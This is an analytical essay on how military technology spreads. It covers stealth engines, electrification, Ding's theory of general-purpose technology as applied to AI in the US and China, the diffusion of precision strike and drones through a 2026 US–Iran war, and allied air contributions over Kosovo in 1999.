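Robert Farley, a professor who writes on defence, thought in The Diplomat (2019) that the article might overturn scholarly thinking on how military technology spreads. But he doubted how far it applied, since China has done very well with weapons simpler than a stealth fighter. His *After China* (2014) had already described the cruise missiles that China developed over two decades and can launch at American ships and bases from land, ships, aircraft and submarines. Farley's *Acquisitions…* attributes such successes to design at the level of the whole system, with Chinese engineers reconfiguring Western and Russian technology that is perhaps half a generation old into more lethal weapons.

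Anti-ship missiles are also far cheaper than the ships they threaten. Gady, who interviewed the brothers for The Diplomat, noted that a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over a million dollars, while the newest American carrier cost over $13 billion. China could buy more than ten thousand missiles for the price of that carrier.

The Gilli brothers accept that some missiles are cheap and comparatively unsophisticated, but they argue that a counter-weapon only cancels an opponent's advantage. A state still needs fighters and carriers to control the air or send forces far from home, they say. China is buying both, which suggests to them that its government does not consider missiles enough. Mauro Gilli also told Gady that leading states can force their rivals to spend more, as the American B-1 bomber did by pushing the Soviet Union into very expensive air defences.

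Farley also objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. The brothers replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that second place in stealth may mean little, because a tiny flaw can let radar detect an aircraft. This is a good answer if the opponent is the United States, but a fighter that would lose to an F-22 may still be better than any aircraft flown by a neighbour without stealth.

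Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also responded to the article in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), an exchange with the Gillis in *International Security*. The two sides disagree about which part of an innovation is scarce. Horowitz argues that the hard part is usually reorganising a force after it acquires the hardware, while the Gillis argue that most states never get equivalent hardware at all.

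China's progress since 2019 supports the brothers' argument about engines. By 2022, 17 years after the F-22 entered service, the J-20 flew with a Chinese engine, the WS-10. *Weapons of woe* describes the WS-10 as less durable than the Russian engine and says it limits how far the J-20 can fly supersonically without an afterburner. Afterburners make aircraft easier to detect. CSIS's *Powering Proliferation* also finds that China's long effort to make its own military engines has had mixed success.

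In missiles, however, China has done more than copy. Trimble's *Has China Caught Up To U.S. Fighter Engine Technology?* lists a Chinese air-to-air missile with a longer range than the most advanced one from the American firm Raytheon, and a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon that China fielded before the United States did. The brothers never claimed that China could not invent, but a forecast of lasting American superiority has to account for Chinese invention. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned that China might match American technology, which the Soviet Union never did.

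The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* goes further and argues that China has caught up with the West or passed it, citing Pakistani claims of aircraft shot down in fighting with India. Air combat tests missiles, radars, pilots and tactics together, so it reveals little about whether China has mastered the F-22's engine. The thesis that complexity makes weapons harder to copy holds up best for the hardest parts of the most complex weapons and is a much weaker guide to the military balance.

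### Electricity in the armed forces

The Gillis write about particular weapons. Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for something broader, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, comes to be used in most industries, and delivers its main benefits only when people redesign other things around it. Factory owners saved very little energy by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, and the main gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work.

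Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply this idea to armed forces. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect war through many small uses as well as new weapons, and to raise the output of factories that supply the forces. They expect both effects to take decades. Under their "industrial dependency hypothesis", forces gain most if they can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Horowitz had suggested that commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow military gaps, and the political scientist Daniel Drezner had argued that general-purpose technologies level power between states. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology is different from adopting it widely, since an army with a single electric generator has not electrified.

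Military electrification was slow even for the leaders. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the Royal Navy equipped ships with wireless in 1900, but by 1914 the navy still had only a patchy global network. Germany did not fit its whole air force with radio until 1938. Experts also misjudged how the technology would be used. Many expected death rays, while Bradley Fiske, the American naval officer who did most to promote electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

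Ding and Dafoe test the hypothesis by comparing Britain and Russia. The Russian navy jammed Japanese radio in 1904, one of the first uses of electronic warfare. But Russia had no leading electrical company and imported critical components. When war cut off the imports, its factories could not replace them. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. German forces intercepted detailed Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners.

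Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its army may have been worse at adapting. To rule this out, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, a narrow technology of the same period. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best matched foreign boats. If general backwardness had caused the failure in radio, Russia should have failed with submarines too.

This is a clever control, but a single pair of countries provides only limited evidence. The submarines also depended on German engines, so the same industrial weakness affected both technologies. Poverty may hurt a country more when it is equipping a whole army than when it is building 18 boats, whether or not the equipment is electrical.

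### Ding's three industrial revolutions

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding extends the argument to whole economies and opposes the "leading sector" view that a country rises by dominating the most important new industry. His historical cases are summarized in the reviews in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because it had enough mechanics and engineers to spread machinery across many trades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster through the American economy and raised its productivity in the 1990s.

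In each case, Ding credits what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that make new engineering knowledge an ordinary qualification. In Britain this meant evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and in the United States, much later, it meant computer science degrees. He also uses a statistical analysis of a wider group of countries to relate software engineering skills to the spread of computers.

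Ding compares the United States and China on AI by their supply of software engineers, how many of their firms adopt new digital technology, and how well their economies absorb information technology in general. China trails on these measures, though it looks strong on research spending, publications and patents, which he sets aside. He concludes that the United States is better placed to train people for AI. He also argues that Washington is wrong to fixate on stopping leaks to China, and warns that it would harm itself by turning away Chinese students who add to its pool of AI engineers.

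Other measures of the two countries only partly capture what he means. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025) gives the United States 68.1 points and China 59.4, but its index includes private investment, notable models and publications, which are closer to the leading-sector view. It also finds three Chinese coastal regions far ahead of the rest of the country. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) tracks where inventors file patents. Places outside China's pioneering hubs produced only about 15 per cent of its AI patents in 2005, but their share has risen sharply since 2010. American AI patenting is more dispersed, but its spread slowed after 2010. Patents measure invention, so they may miss a hospital or factory that uses AI well but invents nothing.

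Evidence on use is closer to Ding's concern and complicates the prediction of a long wait. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, American adults have taken up general-purpose AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. More than half of working-age people use it in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which leads in building models, compared with under 10 per cent in many poorer economies. But reported use in American industries ranges from 18 per cent in the information sector to 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture. The survey also counts asking a chatbot for advice as adoption, though this involves no reorganisation.

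Reviewers raised serious criticisms of Ding's theory in the 2025 roundtable. Drezner argues that it works mainly in retrospect, because nobody can be sure which technology is general-purpose until it has spread. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding doesn't specify in advance which training systems will work, and so risks calling a system good because diffusion followed. Ding concedes that the form of the institutions has varied from one revolution to the next. For identifying general-purpose technologies, he points to work that uses patents to count how many fields have adopted a technology.

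David Kang's explanation is simpler: Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had far fewer people. China has four times the American population, so it could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of the American output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the American total in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65 per cent and is further behind in efficiency than Japan's was. His reply shows that Japan was a real challenger, but it doesn't settle whether slow computerisation or wider stagnation held Japan back.

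### A fighter, a file or electricity

Building a frontier model resembles building a fighter in some respects. Large teams learn by trial and error, and their published papers probably leave out much of what they know. Yet China surpassed GPT-4 in 14 months, whereas followers would trail by a decade or more if the Gillis' argument applied in full. A likely reason is that software teams can test many changes quickly, without a wind tunnel or a test pilot. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI's characteristics speed its spread. It cites the Chinese firm DeepSeek, which matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 after spending $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for its American rival. The $6 million excludes research, staff and hardware, so it understates the cost of catching up.

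The fighter analogy is weakest for a finished model. A spy who steals a fighter's blueprints still has to build the aircraft, but a spy who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs none of the original team's tacit knowledge to run it. The spy doesn't learn how to train a successor, though, so the copy soon falls behind. The Gillis' doubts about theft therefore apply to building frontier models but not to gaining access to them.

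Both theories imply that leaks matter less than governments fear, but for different reasons, and only Ding's reason still holds if model weights are stolen. In his view, a state with stolen weights still needs thousands of people who can fit the technology to particular jobs. Ding and Dafoe therefore advise armed forces to build links with a wide pool of AI engineers and to worry less about star researchers.

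The two accounts disagree about whether civilian skills help an army. Gilli and Gilli hold that modern weapons require such specialised experience that a strong commercial industry no longer gives a state much of a head start. They expect the same of AI weapons, which they think will take heavy investment and much trial and error. Ding and Dafoe hold that an army can't exploit a general-purpose technology without a strong civilian industry. Each account is probably right about different kinds of military work. A country with many software engineers and a small arms industry could use AI for logistics, translation and intelligence reports, but still have to buy the software that flies a combat aircraft.

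The Gillis expect a follower to be late with a given weapon, while Ding and Dafoe expect even the leader to take decades to get the full benefit. Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows the pattern of electricity, the wait could last until around the 2050s, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They also note evidence that such waits have been getting shorter. Since a slow leader gives followers time, on this view a state could begin training its people years after the United States and still not be far behind in using AI.

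Wei and Solingen ask whether AI, unlike earlier technologies, might drive its own diffusion. A model can write the software that connects it to an army's records and explain that software to a clerk, whereas electricity could not help people learn to use it. This would reduce the shortage of skills that Ding considers decisive, and so may shorten the wait for adoption. AI might do less to overcome the kind of resistance that slowed radio in the US Navy. Full integration took about fifteen years because senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority aboard their own ships.

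## How precision strike and its networks spread, 1970s to 2026

Precision strike is a useful test of these theories because it combines a weapon that many states can buy with a network that each state has to build and practise using. The weapon and the network spread at very different speeds, and much of the disagreement about how fast precision strike spread comes from treating them as one thing.

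### From Vietnam to the Gulf War

Guided weapons go back to the Second World War, but American aircrews first relied on them in Vietnam. The Paveway laser-guided bomb steers towards the reflection of a laser beam that the crew holds on the target. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, traces its development partly to political limits on bombing. The US government feared escalation if its bombs killed Soviet or Chinese advisers at North Vietnamese airfields and missile sites, so it restricted attacks on these sites, even when they were firing at American pilots. A bomb that hit only what the crew aimed at made more targets acceptable and let the aircraft stay further from the defences.

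According to Watts, the US Air Force dropped nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs between February 1972 and February 1973. More than 5,100 were direct hits, and of another 4,000, half landed within 25 feet of the target.

Soviet officers thought hardest about what precision weapons meant. The Soviet Union had built up its tanks and other conventional forces in Europe during the 1970s, and precision weapons threatened to make that investment worthless. Soviet theorists described a "reconnaissance-strike complex" made of guided weapons, wide-area sensors, and automated command that connects them fast enough to hit a target before it moves. They expected a single shot to destroy its target 60 to 90 per cent of the time. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote that conventional weapons were approaching weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness.

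The United States was already building something similar. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called Assault Breaker. An airborne radar would find Soviet armour far behind the front, and missiles would scatter guided submunitions over it within minutes. By December 1982 tests in New Mexico had shown that the approach could work. The idea had crossed the Iron Curtain easily, and the Soviet Union had the better theory, but it could not build a comparable system. In 1985 the CIA judged that the Soviets were as much as a decade behind in the digital computers that such a system needs.

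The world first saw the new methods in the 1991 Gulf War. F-117 stealth aircraft flew 2 per cent of the sorties but struck 40 per cent of the strategic targets. Soviet observers concluded that the Americans had combined reconnaissance, command and strike in one system for the first time. Watts argues more cautiously that most of the parts were present, but the coalition had not yet connected them well enough to hit fleeting targets, as the failed hunt for Scud launchers showed.

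In 1991 guided weapons were still not the norm even for the United States, which invented them. *Beyond Precision* (Hacker, 2023), a study of American munitions, puts their share of the bombs and missiles used that year at 7.6 per cent. The share was 29 per cent in 1999, 69 per cent in Afghanistan in 2001 and 68 per cent in Iraq in 2003. Much of the growth came from the Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, a kit that uses GPS satellites to steer an ordinary bomb to a set of coordinates. Unlike laser guidance, it works through cloud, and Watts gives its average cost as about $26,600. In Afghanistan American forces used roughly half of their 10,000 kits in nine weeks, and the Pentagon then raised production from 750 a month to 5,000. The United States thus took about thirty years from its first large-scale use of guided bombs to make them its usual choice.

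### What Marshall's office expected

Andrew Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon unit that compared the United States with its rivals over the long term. In the winter of 1990–91 he asked his assistant Andrew Krepinevich to assess whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich's assessment circulated in July 1992 and was later published as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich 2002). He agreed that a major change in warfare had begun. He thought the United States might prolong its near monopoly for a while but called a long-term monopoly impractical, because other industrial countries had the necessary technology or soon would.

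Krepinevich also sorted countries by when they could compete:

- **Now, if they chose to:** Germany, Japan and the European Union, and possibly Russia, or France with an ally.
- **In about ten years:** China, India and Israel, probably Britain, and perhaps Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Ukraine. France and Russia might belong here instead.
- **Not within twenty years:** everyone else. He expected these states to look for ways around American strengths, as North Vietnam and Iran had done.

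In August 1993 Marshall wrote that long-range precision strike might become "the dominant operational approach". Many people in the American defence debate took this to mean that rivals would soon have it too. War games of the period commonly gave both sides long-range strike systems, according to *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), a study written for the Pentagon by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank.

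The expectation of quick spread was wrong, but it is less clear that Marshall's own forecast was. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted the hypothesis his office was investigating, that a military revolution would transform war over the next "twenty to fifty years". That period ends somewhere between the early 2010s and the 2040s, a range so wide that the forecast is hard to refute.

Germany and Japan, the states Krepinevich thought readiest to build a precision-strike system, did not build one. China, which he had put in the second group with Israel and India, tried hardest. He had ranked countries mainly by money, skills and technology, which proved a poor guide to who would try. He did foresee one reason capable states might not try, suggesting that the United States could discourage friendly states from competing by guaranteeing their security or by lending them satellites and drones in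 a crisis.

His account of which parts would spread has held up better than his list. He expected any advantage based on a single technology to be short-lived and rivals to have most trouble joining many networks together, because this depends on training, technical skill and willingness to reorganise.

### Two decades later

Watts was well placed to check the forecast. He had flown F-4s in Vietnam and served twice in Marshall's office. Taking long-range strike to mean hitting targets hundreds of kilometres away, and a targeting network to mean the means of hitting things that move, his 2013 study gives roughly this picture:

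| | Guided munitions | Long-range strike | Targeting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In bulk from 1972; satellite-guided bombs from 1999 | Cruise missiles in use in the 1991 war | Trials by 1982; incomplete in 1991; real-time strikes by armed drone after 2001 |
| Russia | Producing and exporting by 2013 | Able to build it, with little money to spend | Theory from the 1970s; no equivalent to the American network by 2013 |
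| China | 1,000–1,200 short-range ballistic missiles by 2012 | 75–100 medium-range DF-21 missiles by 2012 | Long-range radars and satellites, unproven against a moving ship |
| Iran | Producing by 2013 | In development | None comparable |
| Britain, France, Sweden, Israel, India, South Korea | Producing by 2013 | None on the American scale | None comparable |

Many states acquired guided munitions, but almost none outside the United States built precision-strike networks. In *Precision Strike*, published in The National Interest, Watts asked why conventional precision strike had not spread as widely or as quickly as atomic weapons did after the Second World War.

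He posed the comparison as a question and gave no counts. By one count, precision strike did spread more slowly than nuclear weapons. Five states had tested a nuclear weapon by 1964, 19 years after the first test. In 2013, 22 years after the Gulf War, one state had long-range precision strike. But a country needed only one test to join the nuclear list, while Watts's list required it to carry out large numbers of strikes in distant theatres and hit moving targets. If producing any guided weapon were enough, ten states would have qualified by 2013, when nine had nuclear weapons.

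The starting date is also doubtful. If the American network was incomplete in 1991, as Watts argues, rivals could not have copied a finished one that year. Armed drones that a crew could fly by satellite link from another continent arrived only after the attacks of September 2001. By December 2011 the US Air Force could keep 57 Predator and Reaper patrols in the air. If the count starts in 2001, followers had been trying for twelve years when Watts wrote, so his surprise looks less warranted.

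### Need, complexity and cost

Watts offers three explanations for the slow spread. One is that no other country needed long-range precision strike as badly as the United States, which had commitments all over the world and, after 2001, fought two long wars in which it hunted individual insurgent leaders. Russia had no money for such a system in the 1990s and, in Watts's view, no pressing use for one in Chechnya or Georgia.

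The wars since 2022 support him on weapons. Once Russia was fighting a large war in Ukraine, it acquired thousands of drones from Iran and then made tens of thousands of its own. China had a strong motive to build a strike network from 1996, when American aircraft carriers moved towards Taiwan during a crisis over the island, but seventeen years later its network was still unproven. A strong motive can produce large stocks of guided weapons in a few years, but it evidently does not produce a working network as quickly.

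Complexity, Watts's second explanation, matters more for the network. Even the United States took a long time to get each part working and keep the parts connected in combat.

Satellites were the most expensive part, and American crews in Nevada could not have flown drones over Afghanistan without them. Data links were often improvised. In 1991, by Krepinevich's account, American units had to rig up their own connections to the GPS satellites. Staffs were a bigger problem than equipment. Commanders received far more information than they could use, while tons of printed maps failed to reach the units that needed them, and some officers worked from grids sketched on paper. Armies had usually responded to such overload by enlarging their headquarters, which Krepinevich says did not help. Businesses had done better by cutting layers of management so that more people saw the information directly.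 He expected officers to resist this, because much of a headquarters' power comes from deciding who sees what.

Skills also decayed. The Air Force disbanded its drone squadrons in 1979 and had to start again in 1996, when it formed a squadron in Nevada to fly Predators. It trained its first class of dedicated drone operators only in 2009. Finally, no service could build the network alone, because a navy missile might depend on an air force radar and an army report. These obstacles have much more to do with what Horowitz calls organisational capital than with the engine problems that the Gillis describe, though the satellites and sensors pose similar technical problems.

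One weakness in this explanation is that Watts takes the American version as the standard. That standard includes finding one man in a moving car on the other side of the world, which is about as hard as targeting gets. Krepinevich pointed out in 1992 that most rivals would have regional aims and would want only to keep American forces out of an area, which takes far less than controlling it. Such a rival can get what it wants with a much less capable network than the American one.

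Watts's remaining explanation is cost. Guidance made accuracy independent of distance, but longer-range weapons still cost more. A long-range air-launched missile, the JASSM-ER, cost about $1.48 million, more than fifty times as much as a JDAM kit. This explains why even the United States bought few long-range weapons, but it explains less well why rich countries such as Germany and Japan bought hardly any. Of Watts's explanations, cost has also held up worst, because long-range drones have since become cheap.

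### Mahnken's account

Thomas Mahnken, a former senior planning official at the Pentagon, agreed that the United States had enjoyed a battlefield edge for some twenty years. But in *Weapons*, an essay on the growth and spread of precision strike, Mahnken (2011) argued that other countries and non-state groups were now acquiring precision weapons and developing countermeasures to them. He expected the United States to become considerably less able to send forces overseas, and its forces and eventually its territory to become more vulnerable.

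*America's Waning Military Edge* dates the wake-up call for planners such as Mahnken to 2006, when the Lebanese group Hezbollah fired a precision-guided weapon in its war with Israel. According to CSBA, nearly all of the roughly 4,000 rockets Hezbollah fired that summer were unguided, and it aimed most of them at whole cities because they were too inaccurate to hit anything smaller. The guided weapon was a sign of what was coming, but one such weapon hardly amounted to a new way of fighting.

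Watts and Mahnken mostly agree about short-range weapons. Watts expected guided rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds to spread widely within ten years, partly because they were getting cheap. A guidance kit costing under $3,000 screws into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell. At a range of 30 kilometres, it cuts the typical miss from 260 metres to about 30, which is within the shell's lethal radius. France, Israel, Sweden, Russia and Germany were among the countries selling guided rockets, shells or mortar rounds in 2010.

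Mahnken and Watts disagree about how hard it is to acquire the capabilities that support precision weapons. *America's Waning Military Edge* quotes Mahnken as saying that adversaries were getting these "vital supporting capabilities" as well as the weapons, and with "a minimum investment". Watts thought the capabilities were extraordinarily difficult to establish. Who is right probably depends on the target. To hit an airbase or a port, an attacker needs coordinates, which it can take from a map, and a satellite signal, which is free. Watts has the better case for moving targets, such as a ship at sea or a launcher on a road.

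### China builds both

China is the rival that set out to build precision weapons and their networks together. Chinese military scholars say the Gulf War led to a complete rethinking of future war, and later American campaigns, including the one over Kosovo in 1999, added to the alarm. According to Hacker, China responded by trying to keep American ships and aircraft too far away to use their precision-strike system, rather than by reproducing that system. It also sought to give them too many well-defended targets if they got close.

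China began its precision-strike buildup with missiles. In 1995 and 1996 it fired ballistic missiles into the waters around Taiwan. By 2012 it had enough accurate short-range missiles to threaten fixed targets all over the island. It acquired these quickly because their targets did not move.

Building a missile that could hit an aircraft carrier was much harder. Watts illustrates this with the DF-21D, a ballistic missile that China designed to hit carriers. The missile takes about ten minutes to reach a ship 1,000 nautical miles away. In that time, a carrier moving at 30 knots can travel five nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square nautical miles. The missile therefore needs updates on the ship's position during flight. China's long-range radars could detect a carrier group far out in the Pacific, but could not locate it precisely enough to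 aim the missile. Chinese engineers concluded that they needed reconnaissance satellites to correct the missile's course until its own sensor could find the ship.

This came together slowly. In early 2010 the American commander in the Pacific said China was testing the missile. In July 2011 the chief of China's general staff said it was still at the research stage. In 2013 Watts noted that China had not yet tested the whole system against a moving target at sea. By then China had put money, talent and political backing into the effort for more than twenty years, since the Gulf War.

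China also made the existing American precision-strike system less effective. Its air defence forces learned from the Serbs, who had kept many of their launchers alive in 1999 by moving and hiding them. Hacker reports estimates that a modern system of the type China operates could shoot down 40 to 85 per cent of the cruise missiles it engages, so an attacker would have to fire several for each hit. The United States had not bought weapons on that scale. It bought an average of 209 Tomahawk cruise missiles a year between 2000 and 2021, but had fired 802 in thirty days in Iraq in 2003. Hacker estimates that American bombers could use up the entire stock of JASSM missiles in less than a week of sustained strikes.

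War on the Rocks now describes China as able to field advanced weapons that match American ones in many areas. No war has tested whether China's staffs and services can work together under attack, which was the hardest part for the United States. In *Who Will Win The Next War?*, a 2026 issue of Foreign Affairs, Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who commanded American forces in the Pacific, calls China's military edge a mirage. Disagreements like this are mostly about capabilities that, unlike missiles, cannot be counted.

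### Satellite navigation

The American Global Positioning System (GPS), one part of the network, became fully operational in 1995. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the signal that civilians and most foreigners received, so that a position could be wrong by around 100 metres. That was accurate enough for a ship in open water but not for hitting a building. When President Clinton ended the practice, the United States kept the ability to deny the signal in a particular region if its security was at stake.

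Other powers paid for their own satellite navigation systems even though they could use GPS for free. Russia inherited GLONASS from the Soviet Union, let it run down in the 1990s for lack of money, and restored the full set of satellites in 2011. The European Union's Galileo began service in December 2016 after about 17 years of work and more than €10 billion. China launched its first BeiDou navigation satellites in 2000 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020, at a reported cost of around $10 billion. Galileo thus arrived 21 years after GPS, and BeiDou's global service arrived 25 years after GPS, although both projects used well-understood physics and had rich sponsors.

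The expense bought independence more than accuracy. Europe is the clearest example, because its governments were American allies that faced no obvious threat of being cut off, yet they still judged that a free service controlled by another government was not good enough for the long run.

In the terms used for AI, few states could build satellite navigation, but nearly all had access to it. Four powers, including the United States, had built global systems, whose signals reach the whole planet and can be picked up with a cheap receiver. Watts observed in 2013 that positioning data was becoming available everywhere, so a country or militia making guided rockets no longer depended on Washington's goodwill. Having several suppliers made access much more secure.

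An enemy can still jam satellite navigation signals. Ukraine now makes long-range drones that navigate without them by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite images. Software has begun to replace a part of the network that took decades to build.

### Cheap drones and the war with Iran

The United States had the chance to lead in small expendable drones long before the war in Ukraine. One project, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, was a flying weapon of about 100 pounds that would search up to 100 square kilometres for a target and destroy it by crashing into it. The Air Force decided not to produce the weapon because officials were uneasy about releasing it without human supervision. The Army took over the design and cancelled its own version in 2010.

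Others later approached the idea through cheaper weapons. In *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, Hammes (2020) expected large numbers of small weapons to challenge armed forces built around a few very expensive ones. Iran's Shahed-136, a drone that flies to a set of coordinates and explodes, fits that description. In Yemen the Houthis, an armed movement that Iran supports, use Shaheds and their own copies to attack ships in the Red Sea. War on the Rocks puts the cost to shipping companies and the US Navy in the billions of dollars, and calls the present an age of "precise mass", in which weapons can be both accurate and numerous.

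The Houthis could hit moving merchant ships without the elaborate network that moving targets usually require. Merchant ships are slow and follow predictable routes through a narrow sea, and most of them broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions. The Houthis therefore largely avoided the problem that China faced with an aircraft carrier.

Paul Scharre, who heads the think tank CNAS, reports in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that Ukraine now produces four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. He adds that drones now cause most Russian casualties and make it hard for either side to gather forces near the front. In the Black Sea, Ukraine sank 13 Russian ships in two years with anti-ship missiles and with drone boats that cost about $300,000 each.

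These small drones also combine the weapon with part of its targeting network. A drone with a camera finds the target, shows it to the operator and then hits it, so one cheap machine does much of what once took a radar aircraft, a headquarters and a bomber. Many Ukrainian drones can fly the last few hundred metres by themselves if jamming cuts the radio link. The drones have limited range and need a great many trained operators, but in a few years they gave Ukraine, whose GDP is less than one per cent of America's, a dense targeting network along its front.

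The 2026 war between the United States and Iran lasted 39 days, from 28 February to 8 April. It tested the new weapons against the United States, the early leader in precision strike.

| | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | More than 13,000 strikes | More than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones launched at countries in the region |
| A typical weapon | Patriot interceptor, $4 million | Shahed drone, about $35,000, or $7,000 by some estimates |
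| Reported effects | Control of the air; Iran's government survived | At least eight US aircraft destroyed or damaged, several radars hit, seven US service members killed |

Iran was launching about 170 weapons a day, roughly half the number of American strikes, though many did not hit their targets. Its missiles destroyed an E-3 radar aircraft worth $300 million, one of 16 in the fleet, and struck five refuelling aircraft. The United States used about half of its Patriot missiles and between 50 and 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors, which defend against ballistic missiles. Replacing them will take years.

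Scharre concludes that the United States is losing the technological dominance it relied on. It used to hold long leads in stealth and guided weapons, and he thinks it will not have one in drones or AI. He adds that such long leads were unusual. He cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in the technology they used. By July 2026, Bloomberg's *New Age of Missiles, Drones Reshapes Battlefields Around the World* (2026) was reporting that conventional ballistic missiles were spreading at unprecedented speed.

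The war supports part of his argument. Iran attacked bases, radars and parked aircraft, as Watts and Mahnken had both expected states with guided weapons to do, and such attacks do not require a live network. It could not stop American aircraft from finding and hitting targets across its territory. The American lead in the network therefore seems to have survived, but it gave less of an advantage than before, because an opponent without a network could now inflict serious damage from far away. Scharre's comparison of drone production also mixes different needs, since Ukraine is holding a long front and most of its drones would be of little use over the Pacific.

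The best forecast of Iran's approach came in a less noticed passage that Krepinevich wrote in 1992. He described a "streetfighter" state, which would combine older missiles and commercial satellite services with a willingness to absorb far more punishment than the United States would. It would try only to deny American forces the use of the air and sea, not to control them itself, and would drag out the war to increase its toll. One of his models was Iran's conduct since the late 1970s.

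### Dating the spread

How long precision strike took to spread depends on what counts as having it. The same history supports very different answers:

| A state has precision strike if it can... | States that qualify | When |
|---|---|---|
| Make guided weapons | Ten | By 2013 |
| Use them by the thousand in a war | The United States, then Russia, Ukraine and Iran among others | From 1972 in the American case; between 2022 and 2026 in the others |
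| Supply its own worldwide satellite positioning | The United States, Russia, China and the EU | 1995 to 2020 |
| Find and hit moving targets at long range within minutes | The United States, with China closest behind | After 2001 in the American case; untested in war in China's |
| Do so in distant theatres, in large numbers | The United States | No follower by 2013 |

Guided weapons spread through purchase, copying and local manufacture, fastest where a war created demand and civilian parts were cheap. The small drones in Ukraine developed from a hobby market that the Chinese firm DJI dominates. Very few states acquired satellites, long-range sensors and the staffs to use them, because each state had to pay for the whole system and then learn to run it.

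In 1992, it would have been right to predict that guided weapons would spread widely within two decades, but wrong to predict the same for long-range strike networks.

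## Kosovo and the gap between the United States and its allies

America's allies, unlike its rivals, had American help in building their strike networks. NATO members had trained with American forces for almost fifty years, agreed on common technical standards with them and bought some of the same aircraft and missiles. If advanced military capabilities spread quickly anywhere, they should have spread among these states. The 1999 Kosovo war is a well-documented test of how far they had spread.

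Kosovo was a Serbian province where about nine people in ten were ethnic Albanians, and Serbian forces were killing them or driving them out. NATO responded on 24 March 1999 with a bombing campaign, Operation Allied Force. Its leaders expected the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, to give in after two to four days, but he held out for 78. Most of the evidence comes from two American reviews. Cohen and Shelton (2000) is a report to Congress on the whole campaign by the US defence secretary and the country's most senior military officer. *European Contributions to Operation Allied Force* (Peters, Johnson and colleagues, 2001), a US Air Force-funded study by the research institute RAND, concentrates on the allies.

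### Who flew what

NATO's official total is 38,004 sorties, where one sortie is one flight by one aircraft. Cohen and Shelton credit the allies with over 15,000 sorties, or about 39 per cent, which leaves about 61 per cent for the United States. Peters and colleagues credit the United States with more than 29,000, about three-quarters of NATO's total, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the American one includes 11,480 flights by transport aircraft, while NATO's counts transport flights only within the region.

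The United States also supplied more than 700 of the 1,055 aircraft. The Congressional Research Service (2000) gives similar figures for the end of the campaign, about 725 of 1,100. By its count, the allies supplied a larger share of the strike aircraft than of the total, 213 of about 535. The American lead was much larger in support aircraft, including tankers, jammers, transports and reconnaissance planes, which made up about 70 per cent of the American aircraft.

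Peters and colleagues break down the sorties of the main European air forces by mission:

| | All sorties | Ground attack | Air patrol | Suppressing air defences | Refuelling | Reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2,414 | 1,217 | 458 | 0 | 389 | 230 |
| Britain | 1,950 | 1,101 | 148 | 4 | 291 | 205 |
| Netherlands | 1,252 | 429 | 656 | 0 | 126 | 41 |
| Italy | 1,081 | 448 | 362 | 170 | 90 | 10 |
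| Germany | 636 | 0 | 0 | 414 | 0 | 205 |

The five totals add up to 7,333, less than half of the 15,000 that Cohen and Shelton report for all the allies. The smaller contingents are very unlikely to have flown the rest, so the two sources evidently use different counting methods.

The mix of missions is more informative than the totals. More than half of the Dutch sorties were air patrols, which guard against enemy aircraft, although the Yugoslav air force posed little threat after the first week. Dutch F-16s could attack at night, but according to Peters and colleagues they carried no guided bombs, so they had less and less to do as NATO tightened its rules to protect civilians. The patrols did discourage a surprise attack on Italy, where many of the aircraft were based, and they gave governments a combat role to show their voters.

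Sortie counts are therefore a poor measure of capability. A patrol over empty sky counts the same as a flight by a B-2 bomber, which flew from the United States and could hit several targets through cloud.

Political limits on targeting also hid some of the allies' weaknesses. When the bombing started, NATO had 169 targets on file and had approved 51 of them. In the early weeks, all 19 member governments had to approve each new target. The Netherlands, for example, opposed bombing Milosevic's palace because it held a Rembrandt. NATO had more aircraft than approved targets, so when an allied crew could not fly at night or in cloud, planners could give the mission to the Americans with little effect on the result. Peters and colleagues consider the campaign a poor basis for comparing American and allied performance, partly because the Americans could not fight at the speed they preferred. A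 faster war would probably have exposed a wider gap.

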